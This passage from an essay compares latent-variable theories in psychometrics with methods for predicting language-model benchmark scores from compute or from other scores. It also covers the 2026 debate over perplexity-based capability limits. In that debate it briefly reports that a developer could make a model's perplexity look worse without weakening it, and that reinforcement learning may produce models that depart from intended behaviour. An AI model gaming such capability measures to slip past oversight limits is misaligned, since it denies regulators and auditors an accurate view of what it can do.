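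These theories can be hard to tell apart by their predictions. In *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics*, Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues (2018) showed that a network in which every item influences every other equally can produce exactly the same probabilities as a model with one latent trait. The network comes from the physics of magnets, where each particle points up or down and tends to align with the others. The trait model is a version of the Rasch model, which is standard in educational testing.

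Code each answer as x = 1 for yes and x = −1 for no, and let s be the sum of the answers. In the simplest network, the probability of a pattern is proportional to

exp(v s² / 2)

where v measures how strongly the items influence one another. The square of s contains a product for every pair of items, and each product is 1 when the two answers agree and −1 when they differ. Patterns with more agreement are therefore more probable.

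Now let θ be a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and variance v. To average exp(sθ) over θ, we multiply it by the normal density, which gives an exponent of sθ − θ²/(2v). Completing the square turns this into

v s² / 2 − (θ − v s)² / (2v)

The second part belongs to another normal density, with mean v s and the same variance, so it integrates to 1. What remains is the identity

average of exp(sθ) = exp(v s² / 2)

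The right-hand side is the network's formula. On the left-hand side, s is a sum, so exp(sθ) is a product of factors with one item each, exp(x₁θ) × exp(x₂θ) × exp(x₃θ) and so on. The answers are therefore independent given θ, and the chance of a yes on each item is exp(θ) / (exp(θ) + exp(−θ)), which rises with θ. This makes the left-hand side a latent trait model. The physicist Mark Kac used essentially the same identity in 1968 to study magnets.

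We can check this on the three questions from before. When all the answers agree, s is 3 or −3, so s² is 9. When they are mixed, s² is 1. If v is about 0.275, each uniform pattern is exp(4v), or about 3, times as probable as each mixed one. The two uniform patterns have weight 3 each and the six mixed ones have weight 1 each, for a total of 12. Each uniform pattern therefore has probability 1/4 and each mixed one has probability 1/12, as above.

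A network theorist and a trait theorist also make the same prediction about any person's next answer. Of the people who say yes to the first two questions, three quarters say yes to the third. The network theorist thinks this is because the first two answers influence the third, while the trait theorist thinks it is because two yeses indicate a high value of θ, which makes a third yes more likely.

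The derivation starts from a normal density, but the trait isn't normally distributed among the people tested. We have to reweight that density to make the probabilities of yes and no add up to 1 for each θ, and this produces a mixture of normal curves, one for each possible total. The example has four curves with equal weights and means of about −0.82, −0.27, 0.27 and 0.82. When the influences are weak, the mixture looks much like a single normal curve. A model with an exactly normal trait makes a slightly different prediction, so the network is not equivalent to it.

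When the items influence each other unequally, the network corresponds to several traits. Epskamp and colleagues give an example with three items, in which the first is linked to the second and the second to the third. Each item also has a slight tendency towards no, so all three answers are no with probability 0.35 and yes with probability 0.19. This network is equivalent to a model in which one trait raises all three items and another raises the first while lowering the third, with both traits a by-product of the links.

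The network also doesn't determine a unique set of traits. An item's influence on itself doesn't affect the probabilities, because x² is 1 for both answers, but it does change the traits we get when we convert the network. In the example with equal influences, one choice of self-influence gives a single trait and another gives three. Marsman and colleagues show two sets of factor loadings, which measure how strongly each answer depends on a trait, that look very different but give the same distribution of answers. They also mention a third way for correlations to arise. If researchers study only people admitted to a clinic, and any of several symptoms can lead to admission, the symptoms may correlate among the patients even if they don't in the population.

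An intervention could distinguish the theories even when the answers alone can't. Suppose someone teaches everyone to answer yes to the first question in the example and changes nothing else. If the answers influence one another as the network describes, the proportion who say yes to the third question rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If a trait causes all the answers and the teaching doesn't change the trait, the proportion stays at 1/2.

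### The case for real latent causes

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, agree that a good fit doesn't prove that a latent variable exists. They cite Wood's demonstration that coin tosses, treated as answers to test items, fit the Rasch model perfectly. They also note that a model with five continuous personality factors can produce the same averages and correlations as a model with six distinct types of people. The data used in an ordinary factor analysis therefore can't show whether people differ in degree or in kind.

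They nevertheless argue that the usual way of working with latent variables makes sense only if the variables are real. One alternative is to treat a latent variable as just a weighted sum of the scores, but then every test has its own latent variable. The variable for items a and b differs from the variable for items b and c, so nobody can state the hypothesis that all three items measure the same thing. Adaptive testing, which gives people different questions in order to compare them on one ability, would make no sense either.

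Another argument concerns measurement error. If John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test, test theory allows that Jane may still be more intelligent, and it gives the probability of such a mistake. But ranking John above Jane can be a mistake only if there is a fact about who is more intelligent. Someone who thinks psychologists invent the variable should therefore speak of determining its value instead of estimating it.

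Psychologists usually model answers to test questions as effects of a latent variable. They think, for example, that being dominant leads people to say yes to questions about wanting power. Sociologists model socioeconomic status the other way round, as a composite of income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases a person's status rather than resulting from it. According to Borsboom and colleagues, psychologists who model answers as effects of a trait commit themselves to the trait's existence.

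These arguments show that psychologists who use such models usually reason as realists, and that replacing "intelligence" with "the sum of the scores" would change their theory. But the arguments don't show that the theory is true, and a psychologist who shares van Fraassen's view can use the model and its theory of error without believing in the trait.

Even a realist has to be careful about what a latent variable causes. Suppose that people at John's level of intelligence have a 70 per cent chance of answering a certain question correctly. This may mean that John himself would succeed on 70 per cent of attempts, or that 70 per cent of such people always succeed and the others always fail, in which case chance plays no part in John's answer. Data from a single round of testing fit both interpretations. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that standard models can support the claim that differences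 in intelligence cause differences in scores between people, but not the claim that John's intelligence caused his answer.

Weinberger objected in 2015 that any cause must act within individuals. Borsboom's reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits him with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are. To test such an assumption for one person, one would have to ask them the same question many times and erase their memory after each attempt. This is impossible with people, but one can restart a language model from the same state as often as one likes.

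### Questionnaire items against trait scores

If a trait is the only connection between a questionnaire and some outcome, the individual answers should not improve predictions of that outcome beyond a good measure of the trait. In the network example, the sum of the answers contains all their information about θ. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* defends sum scores more generally, because in a wide range of models people with higher totals tend to have more of the latent trait. One can therefore compare predictions from total scores with predictions from the individual answers.

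Seeboth and Mõttus (2018) did this in *Successful Explanations Start with Accurate Descriptions*. They used data on 8,719 people from the National Child Development Study, which follows people born in Britain during one week of 1958. The participants had answered a 50-item questionnaire, which psychologists normally reduce to scores on the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. Seeboth and Mõttus predicted 40 life outcomes, once from the five scores and once from the 50 answers. They fitted each model on one part of the sample and tested it on another, and repeated this with 100 random divisions. To reduce overfitting, they used regression that penalizes large coefficients.

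The models with 50 answers tended to predict better, explaining on average about 30 per cent more of the variation in the outcomes. This held for both broad outcomes and specific behaviours. When Seeboth and Mõttus removed from each answer the part that the five traits account for, the remainders predicted the outcomes almost as well as the full answers.

This is strong evidence that the five traits miss some of the information in the questionnaire that matters for people's lives. It isn't evidence that the traits don't exist, because an answer may reflect both a trait and a more specific habit or attitude, and the habit or attitude may be what affects the outcome. Nor does the study favour a network model in particular, since a model with many narrow traits would also explain why the items do better.

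Sample size also matters. Suppose five trait scores can explain 5 per cent of the variation in an outcome and 50 items can explain at most 6.5 per cent, which is 30 per cent more. With ordinary regression, the errors in estimating 50 coefficients outweigh the additional information until the sample reaches about 2,800 people. With 500 people, the five trait scores would predict new cases somewhat better than guessing the average for everyone, but the 50 items would predict them worse.

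## Predicting benchmark scores from training compute (2020 to 2026)

Skinner advised psychologists to look for a law relating water deprivation directly to drinking. AI researchers have looked for a similar law relating the compute used to train a language model directly to its test scores. This is the strongest case for leaving out capability terms, because the law needs only one observable input, which developers can choose before training.

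### From compute to loss to scores

During pretraining, the main phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/2 has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. This model's perplexity is 2, the same as for a fair guess between two tokens.

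In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls along a predictable curve as models get larger and train on more text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that a fixed compute budget goes furthest when size and text grow in proportion. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, give the usual formula:

L ≈ E + A / N^α + B / D^β

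N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other five numbers to data. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model or how long the training text. If α is 0.3, for example, a model ten times as large has about half as much loss from limited size. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so a model with 13 billion parameters and 13 trillion training tokens takes about 10²⁴ operations to train. Kearns thinks faith in these laws is largely responsible for the surge of investment in AI during the 2020s.

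A law about loss is not yet a law about benchmarks. A score can't rise above 100 per cent, so it can't go on improving in the same way forever. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, cite a 2024 study by Owen for the observation that scores generally follow a rough S-shape as compute grows. The simplest curve of this kind is

score = S(β log C + α), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

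C is training compute, β sets how steeply the score rises and α sets where the rise begins. This α and β are unrelated to the exponents in the loss formula. With base-10 logarithms, β = 2 and α = −48, the score is 12 per cent at 10²³ operations, 50 per cent at 10²⁴ and 88 per cent at 10²⁵. The formula is a complete direct predictor that uses two numbers for each benchmark and does not refer to any ability.

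### Substituting the capability away

Someone who believes in capabilities puts a link in the middle. Let a model's capability θ depend on its compute, and let its score depend on θ:

θ = t log C + v

score = S(bθ + a)

Here b is the benchmark's loading on the capability. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

score = S(bt log C + bv + a)

This is the direct curve, with β = bt and α = bv + a. Conversely, given any direct curves, we can set t = 1 and v = 0 and use each benchmark's β and α as its b and a. The "capability" is then log compute under another name. So within one family of models, which share a design and a training method and differ mainly in size and amount of training text, the capability term changes no prediction and can be removed by substitution, as Hull's anger variable was.

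Adding more capabilities doesn't help. With three of them, bt becomes b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + b₃t₃, and bv becomes a similar sum. Each sum is still a single number, so the result is a curve with one β and one α. A researcher could credit the family with fifty capabilities and predict the same scores. In Miller's terms, there is only one treatment here, so the rank-one test doesn't apply.

This elimination assumes that training compute exactly determines capability. If a model did better than expected from its compute on many benchmarks, a shared quantity could help predict its remaining scores, just as thirst could explain correlated behaviors among rats equally deprived of water. But that prediction would use the model's other scores as well as its compute.

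The capability term is more useful when there are many model families, because developers get different results from the same compute. Suppose there are 20 families and 30 benchmarks. Fitting a separate curve for each pair takes 600 curves with two parameters each, or 1,200 parameters. If the benchmarks instead share three capabilities, each benchmark needs three loadings and a constant, and each family needs a slope and a starting level for each capability. That makes 120 parameters for the benchmarks and 120 for the families, or 240 in total. Twelve of these are redundant because the units, zero points and mixture of the capabilities are arbitrary.

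The difference is clearest when a new model family comes out. To fit its curves directly, we have to test at least two of its models on all 30 benchmarks, which takes at least 60 scores. If we already know the loadings, the family adds only six unknowns. Without noise, testing two models on three suitable benchmarks would determine all six, and we could then predict the other 54 scores. The 600 separate curves don't give us these testable predictions.

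Cai and colleagues go further by giving all families the same slopes, so that only their starting levels differ. If compute is the only input, the example then takes 183 numbers, before allowing for redundancy. They applied their model to 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested freely available models on the same questions. They conclude that skill-specific patterns describe the results better than one aggregate law.

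However, different loadings can fit the data equally well, so the equations don't determine what the capabilities are, just as with the traits that Marsman and colleagues derived from networks. Cai and colleagues therefore choose "anchor" benchmarks in advance, assume that each depends on only one capability, and use these anchors to interpret a capability as, for example, "mathematics".

### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

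The direct curve is simple, but it often fits less well than the law for loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) and Lourie and colleagues (2025) among the work showing that predictions of benchmark scores are much noisier and less reliable than predictions of loss. It attributes this to abilities that appear suddenly, noisy scoring and differences in how developers train their models. In controlled conditions, accuracy often does follow a simple law in compute. The poor fit may therefore be due more to the many things besides compute that vary in practice than to the idea of a direct law.

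One difficulty is that scores on the flat, early part of the curve give little information about later scores. Compare the curve above, with β = 2 and a midpoint at 10²⁴ operations, with a flatter one that has β = 1.5 and a midpoint at 10^24.7. At 10²² operations they give scores of 1.8 and 1.7 per cent, and at 10²¹ both are below half a per cent. These differences are too small to detect with a benchmark of a few hundred questions. At 10²⁴, one curve gives 50 per cent and the other 26. Ho and colleagues, again citing Owen, note that forecasts are especially hard before a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve.

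A capability term doesn't remove this problem. We could estimate a model's capability from easier benchmarks, but to predict its score on a new, hard benchmark we also need to know how hard that benchmark is. Ho and colleagues estimate both quantities, and they suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have scored well on them yet.

A lower loss also doesn't always mean a higher benchmark score, because loss depends on the probability a model gives to the right answer, while a multiple-choice score depends only on whether that answer gets the highest probability. Suppose two models each answer two questions with two options. One gives the right answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, so it gets one question right, with a perplexity of about 1.67. The other gives both right answers 0.55, so it gets both right but has a higher perplexity, about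 1.82. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) studies this mismatch mathematically and shows that choosing the model with the lower perplexity doesn't always select the more accurate one.

Some researchers therefore predict in two steps, from compute to loss and then from loss to score. This restores a middle link to the chain, but loss is an observational term, since anyone with access to the model and the text can calculate it. Skinner was willing to accept middle links that could be measured independently in this way.

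### The best score a compute budget can buy

Post-training, in which developers train a pretrained model further to follow instructions, reason or specialize in some field, makes scores vary widely even among models with the same pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues avoid much of this noise by predicting a high score, which 98 per cent of models with a given pretraining compute don't exceed, rather than the average. They call this score a capability boundary, although it is defined by scores alone and involves no capability in the theoretical sense.

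Their data cover about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 2,400 that they tested themselves, with releases up to March 2026. The boundary for each benchmark is an S-curve in log compute with an adjustable floor and ceiling:

boundary = y₀ + L × S(a + β log C)

For models with 10²⁴ operations of pretraining, the fitted curves give these scores:

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Attainable score (%) |
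|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8 |
| BBH | Complex reasoning | 70.0 |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard mathematics problems | 53.9 |
| GPQA | Expert scientific knowledge | 42.4 |
| MuSR | Reasoning over long texts | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56.3 |

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods between 2022 and March 2025, fitted the curves on one period and checked them on the next. Ideally, 98 per cent of the later models would fall below the curve. The actual share differed from this by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a horizontal line that ignores compute. On four of the six benchmarks, the overall share was within 2 points of 98 per cent.

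These errors are less impressive than they look, because a rule that predicts nothing can also come close to the target of 98 per cent. The rule "no model scores above 100 per cent" covers every model, so it misses the target by only 2 points. The pinball loss is more informative because it also measures how far each score is from the curve. With scores running from 0 to 1, the penalty is 0.98 for each unit by which a model's score exceeds the curve and 0.02 for each unit by which it falls short. If models average 40 per cent, the empty rule has a loss of about 0.012 per model. The S-curve's loss was 0.0049 and the horizontal line's was 0.0062, so knowing the compute reduced the loss by about a fifth. This is real predictive power, but the tests covered only levels of compute found in both periods. They show that the curves usually hold from one period to the next, not that they can be extended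 to much larger models.

Mathematics was the main exception. Later models exceeded the old boundary more often than expected, including those released after the leaderboard closed in March 2025. The boundary rose mainly at the high end of compute. A separate analysis, based on model size instead of compute, gives an idea of how much scores rose. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score rose from 3 to 94 per cent on MATH Level 5 between the start and end of the data, and from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Later models of the same size may have trained on more text, and so used more compute, which could explain part of the gain.

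The direct law therefore needs a date, because it gives the score that a given amount of compute could achieve with the methods of a particular period. The theory with a middle link has the same weakness, because new methods change t and v. But the middle link, like the hidden property in the phosphorus example, offers some guidance on what to expect next. If a new method has raised mathematical ability, scores should rise even on mathematics benchmarks not yet used to test the new models.

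Zhang and colleagues also condensed the six scores into a few summary dimensions. Three of these account for about 95 per cent of the variation among models, but only one clearly increases with pretraining compute, so compute is a poor guide to the other two.

If two benchmarks both follow S-curves in log compute, we can even remove compute from the prediction by solving one curve for compute and substituting the result into the other. This gives a straight-line relation between the log odds of the two scores, where the log odds are log(score / (1 − score)). Zhang and colleagues used this relation to check whether scores on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, were suspiciously high in models released after the questions became public. They found no clear sign of this across 90 models.

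This is useful because outsiders often don't know a model's compute. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said people tend to overestimate that compute. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many took far fewer. Anyone who enters a wrong compute estimate into a direct predictor will attribute the resulting error to the benchmark curve.

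### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026, the question of whether one observable could stand in for capability became part of a dispute about AI safety. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that methods aimed at specific capabilities mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a huge body of text. He proposed that developers compare models by perplexity and agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

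Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI was therefore proposing an observable measure but describing it as an approximation to something else. As Borsboom and colleagues argued about test scores, it makes sense to call a measure an approximation only if there is something for it to approximate.

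Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim 2026). A forecast of loss may therefore be precise without showing which tasks a model will be able to do.

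Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He infers that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

Anthropic responded on 4 December, when Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and a co-discoverer of the scaling laws, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarizes in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Loss doesn't reflect progress from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises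 tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Developers can make the loss worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining alone would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend.

Kaplan supported the first point with scores from an internal Anthropic index of overall capability. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary, adds the losses:

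| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

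The index is an estimate of a latent variable, so a sceptic might object that Kaplan is using a theoretical term to discredit an observable one. But the ranking doesn't depend on Anthropic's figures. A year earlier, Ho and colleagues used public benchmark results to estimate the capabilities of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 at 1.77, 2.09, 2.28 and 2.51 on their own scale, which is the same order with much the same spacing. The sceptic can also state Kaplan's objection without an index, by saying that models with equal loss get very different benchmark scores.

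The objection about gaming is harder to state without a capability term. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, although it may be extremely capable. They expect subtler tricks to be harder to detect, but they still support the proposal if competent auditors check the models. Calling this cheating means saying that the model is better than its perplexity indicates. That could mean only that it does well on other tests, but auditors would also want to include tests that nobody has run yet, and a capability term is a convenient way to refer to all of them.

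Even honestly reported perplexities are hard to compare between companies, because they depend on how each model splits text into tokens. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. If another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although both gave the whole word the same probability. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. The fault is in the per-token unit, and dividing the total loss by the number of words or characters instead corrects for it.

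The reinforcement learning objection is a more serious problem for the direct predictor. An opponent of capability terms can add reinforcement learning as another input, but then there are two causes and many benchmarks, so the rank-one test applies. The results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that a single capability would fail it. Post-training adds little on MMLU-Pro, where pretrained models already score close to the attainable boundary, but it adds a lot on hard mathematics and instruction following, where they fall well short of it. More pretraining compute raises the boundary on both MMLU-Pro and mathematics. The two kinds of training therefore affect the benchmarks in different proportions, which a single intermediate quantity can't explain unless much of the gain in mathematics comes from practice on problems that resemble the test.

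## Predicting benchmark scores from other scores (2024 to 2026)

Companies often keep a model's training compute secret but publish its scores on dozens of benchmarks. A direct predictor can start from those scores instead of compute. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on another, we can predict a missing score from the known ones without mentioning abilities. Some prediction methods put a few factors between the known scores and the missing ones, and others don't. Both kinds can use the same inputs, so comparing them is a better test of whether the factors are needed than the compute curves were.

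### Capabilities defined as sums of scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, built scaling laws from about 100 existing models instead of training new ones. They assumed that all model families share a few capabilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. As in the compute predictions, a straight line relates compute to capability and an S-curve relates capability to score.

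To find the capabilities, they applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, then the sum that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation and the first three together for about 97 per cent. If the eight benchmarks were unrelated and equally variable, any three components would account for only 37.5 per cent.

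The first component gives weight to every benchmark, so Ruan and colleagues call it general capability. The second emphasizes mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Within each model family, log compute accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in the first component, which makes general capability nearly interchangeable with log compute.

They used the components for three kinds of prediction. Some abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow followed a smooth S-curve, which they could fit using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent by fitting a curve to models weaker than GPT-3.5. They also predicted how much stronger models would gain from techniques such as chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

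These capabilities are as easy to remove as specific gravity, because each has an explicit definition in terms of scores. Let B₁ to B₈ be a model's scores on the eight benchmarks and S₁ to S₃ its three components. The prediction for a new task is

log odds of the score = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

Each S is a weighted sum of the Bs, so substitution gives

log odds of the score = w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + w₈B₈ + α

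The second equation has no capability term and makes the same predictions. Ruan and colleagues present this as an advantage because nobody has to estimate a latent variable for each model.

After the substitution, the eight weights are still restricted. Three βs determine all of them, so fitting the curve to a new task takes four adjustable numbers instead of nine. If researchers have tested only ten models as agents, a formula with nine free numbers will fit almost any ten results, while one with four will not. The restriction is useful, but it is a claim only about weights and scores. Borsboom and colleagues' complaint about weighted sums also applies, because replacing one of the eight benchmarks would define three different "capabilities".

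### BenchPress and the rank of the score table

This method needs every model to have taken nearly all of the same benchmarks, but public results for recent models are much less complete. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected scores from company announcements, technical reports and leaderboards up to May 2026. After they dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight, their table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks had 2,604 scores, filling 23.3 per cent of the cells. They kept only one version of each model and each benchmark, because a predictor could otherwise copy a missing score from a near-duplicate.

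They found that the table behaves as if it had rank two. In Miller's rank-one table for thirst, every row was a multiple of every other row. In a table of rank two, every row is a weighted sum of the same two rows. Here is an invented example, on a scale where 0 is the average for each benchmark:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 3 |

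Row B is not a multiple of row A, so one number per model isn't enough. If we know rows A and B and model C's first two scores, 7 and 5, we can predict its third. The only combination of rows A and B that gives 7 and 5 is twice row B minus row A. If the table has rank two, model C's knowledge score must therefore be 3, so a score of 6 would rule out rank two.

Real scores contain noise, so no real table has a rank of exactly two. Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead hid some scores and tested how many factors best predicted them. The error was lowest with two factors and rose when they added more. To check that the predictions didn't just rely on closely related models, they removed the 17 newest models and predicted each from the older ones plus two thirds of its own scores. Two factors were again best on the transformed scale that their final method uses, but two and three did about equally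 well on the original scale.

They also looked at parts of the table with no gaps, where two components always accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation. This is weaker evidence because these parts are small. The one with 13 benchmarks has only six models, so it can't have more than five components after the averages are subtracted.

Their predictor, BenchPress, works as follows:

1. It converts each percentage score to log odds, so that a rise from 98 to 99 per cent counts for more than a rise from 50 to 51.
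2. For each benchmark, it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so that easy and hard benchmarks share a scale.
3. It gives each model an offset, which is the model's average on this scale.
4. It fits two numbers for each model and two loadings for each benchmark to whatever the offsets leave unexplained. It starts with random loadings, finds the best numbers for the models, then holds those fixed and finds the best loadings, and repeats. A small penalty on large values limits overfitting. BenchPress runs this ten times from different starting points and averages the results.
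5. To predict a missing score, it multiplies the model's two numbers by the benchmark's two loadings, adds the products to the offset and reverses the first two steps.

Suppose a model has an offset of 0.5 and numbers 1.2 and −0.4, and a benchmark has loadings 0.5 and 0.25. The sum is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.0, or one standard deviation above the benchmark's average. If that average is 0.4 in log odds and the standard deviation is 1, the predicted log odds are 1.4, a score of about 80 per cent.

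BenchPress uses three numbers per model, because the offset is a third number with the same loading on every benchmark. "Two numbers per model" describes the best result of the search over ranks. A method with two factors and no offset had a median error of 5.10 points, compared with 4.63 for BenchPress.

To measure these errors, Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeatedly hid half of each model's known scores. Guessing the benchmark's average gave a median error of about 10 points, twice that of BenchPress. Some of the remaining error comes from the scores themselves, since different testing software can shift the same model's result by more than 5 points. Some errors are much larger than the median, so an interval has to span about 27 points to contain the true score 90 per cent of the time.

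### Predicting without factors

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tried regression between benchmarks, which uses no factors. To predict a model's score on one benchmark, the method fits a straight line from each of up to seven correlated benchmarks, then averages the predictions, giving more weight to the lines that fit better. Each line needs at least five models with scores on both benchmarks, and the method makes no prediction where there are too few.

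The best version of this regression had a median error of 4.64 points, almost the same as BenchPress, but it made predictions for only 84 per cent of the hidden scores, while BenchPress made predictions for all of them. In a repeat of the comparison in August 2026, on a larger table of 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress had a median error of 4.43 points. The best regression had a median error of 4.49 points and made predictions for 79 per cent of the scores.

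These medians come from different sets of cells. Regression leaves a cell blank when there is little evidence to predict it from, and predictions generally get worse with less evidence. BenchPress's median includes the cells that regression skipped, so its error on the cells that both methods filled is probably somewhat below 4.63. Even so, the factors' main advantage seems to be that they fill more cells.

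Predicting any benchmark from any combination of the others by regression requires knowing how each pair varies together. For 133 benchmarks, the covariance table has 8,911 entries (133 variances and 8,778 covariances), more than three times the number of available scores. If the two factors account for all the correlations, 266 loadings, two per benchmark, determine the whole table together with each benchmark's own variance.

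Latent factors also let us estimate correlations that we can't calculate directly from scores. With a single factor, two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 must have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. This holds even if no model has taken both, provided that we could estimate the loadings using other benchmarks. Regression couldn't predict one score from the other in that case, because fitting it requires models with both scores.

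With enough data, the advantage disappears. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) predicted scores from correlations alone. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8 and a model is 1.5 standard deviations above average on one, its predicted score on the other is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 standard deviations above average. When several scores are known, the formula gives less weight to those that are correlated with each other. If two benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.8 with the target and 0.9 with each other, each gets a weight of 0.8 / 1.9, or about 0.42. A model that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both then gets a prediction of about 1.26, barely more than the 1.2 from one benchmark.

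Smola used results for 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Scores on five well-chosen subjects accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the other 52. Using a low-rank method to fill in the table of scores was not significantly better. With over 310,000 scores and only 1,596 pairs of subjects, there is enough data to estimate every correlation separately, so factors do not improve the predictions.

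The same method failed on a smaller table from the BenchPress project, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. The estimated correlations implied that five benchmarks should account for 75.6 per cent of the variation in the others, but the predictions were slightly worse than guessing the average. The table has only about 1,370 scores from which to estimate correlations for 1,176 pairs of benchmarks. BenchPress starts from half of a model's scores rather than five benchmarks at most, so the comparison does not show that factors succeed exactly where correlations fail. The error measures also differ. BenchPress uses median error, which is insensitive to large misses, whereas Smola's measure uses squared errors, which large misses dominate.

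The count isn't the whole explanation either. Smola combined nine leaderboards into a table of 114 benchmarks, with about 4,200 scores and 6,441 pairs of benchmarks. Five benchmarks still accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in the rest. When he used only a tenth of the models to estimate the correlations, that share fell to about 14 per cent, but it hardly changed on the MMLU table.

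His tables also make it doubtful that two is the true number of dimensions. He needed two components to account for 90 per cent of the variation on the MMLU subjects, but six for a set of 56 text-analysis tasks and eight for the combined leaderboards. The number of factors that predicts best depends on how much data is available to estimate them, as with Akaike's criterion. With 2,604 scores, a third factor may be real and still make predictions worse, because the error in estimating it outweighs what it contributes. Zeng and Papailiopoulos treat rank two as a property of their current table that may change as the table grows.

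### Two quantities without names

Suppes and Zanotti's theorem shows that it is trivial to say some hidden variable explains a set of correlated answers, because the variable can just be a record of the answers. Similarly, any score table with 84 rows has a rank of at most 84, so we can always rebuild it from 84 quantities. The claim that we can rebuild the table from a set of quantities becomes substantive when the set is small.

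If a complete table of scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks has rank two, 430 numbers determine it, apart from each benchmark's average and spread. There are two numbers for each model and each benchmark, minus four that are redundant. The other 10,742 cells follow from them. With m treatments and n measures, Miller's single intermediary gave (m − 1)(n − 1) predictions that could have turned out false, and two quantities still give (m − 2)(n − 2).

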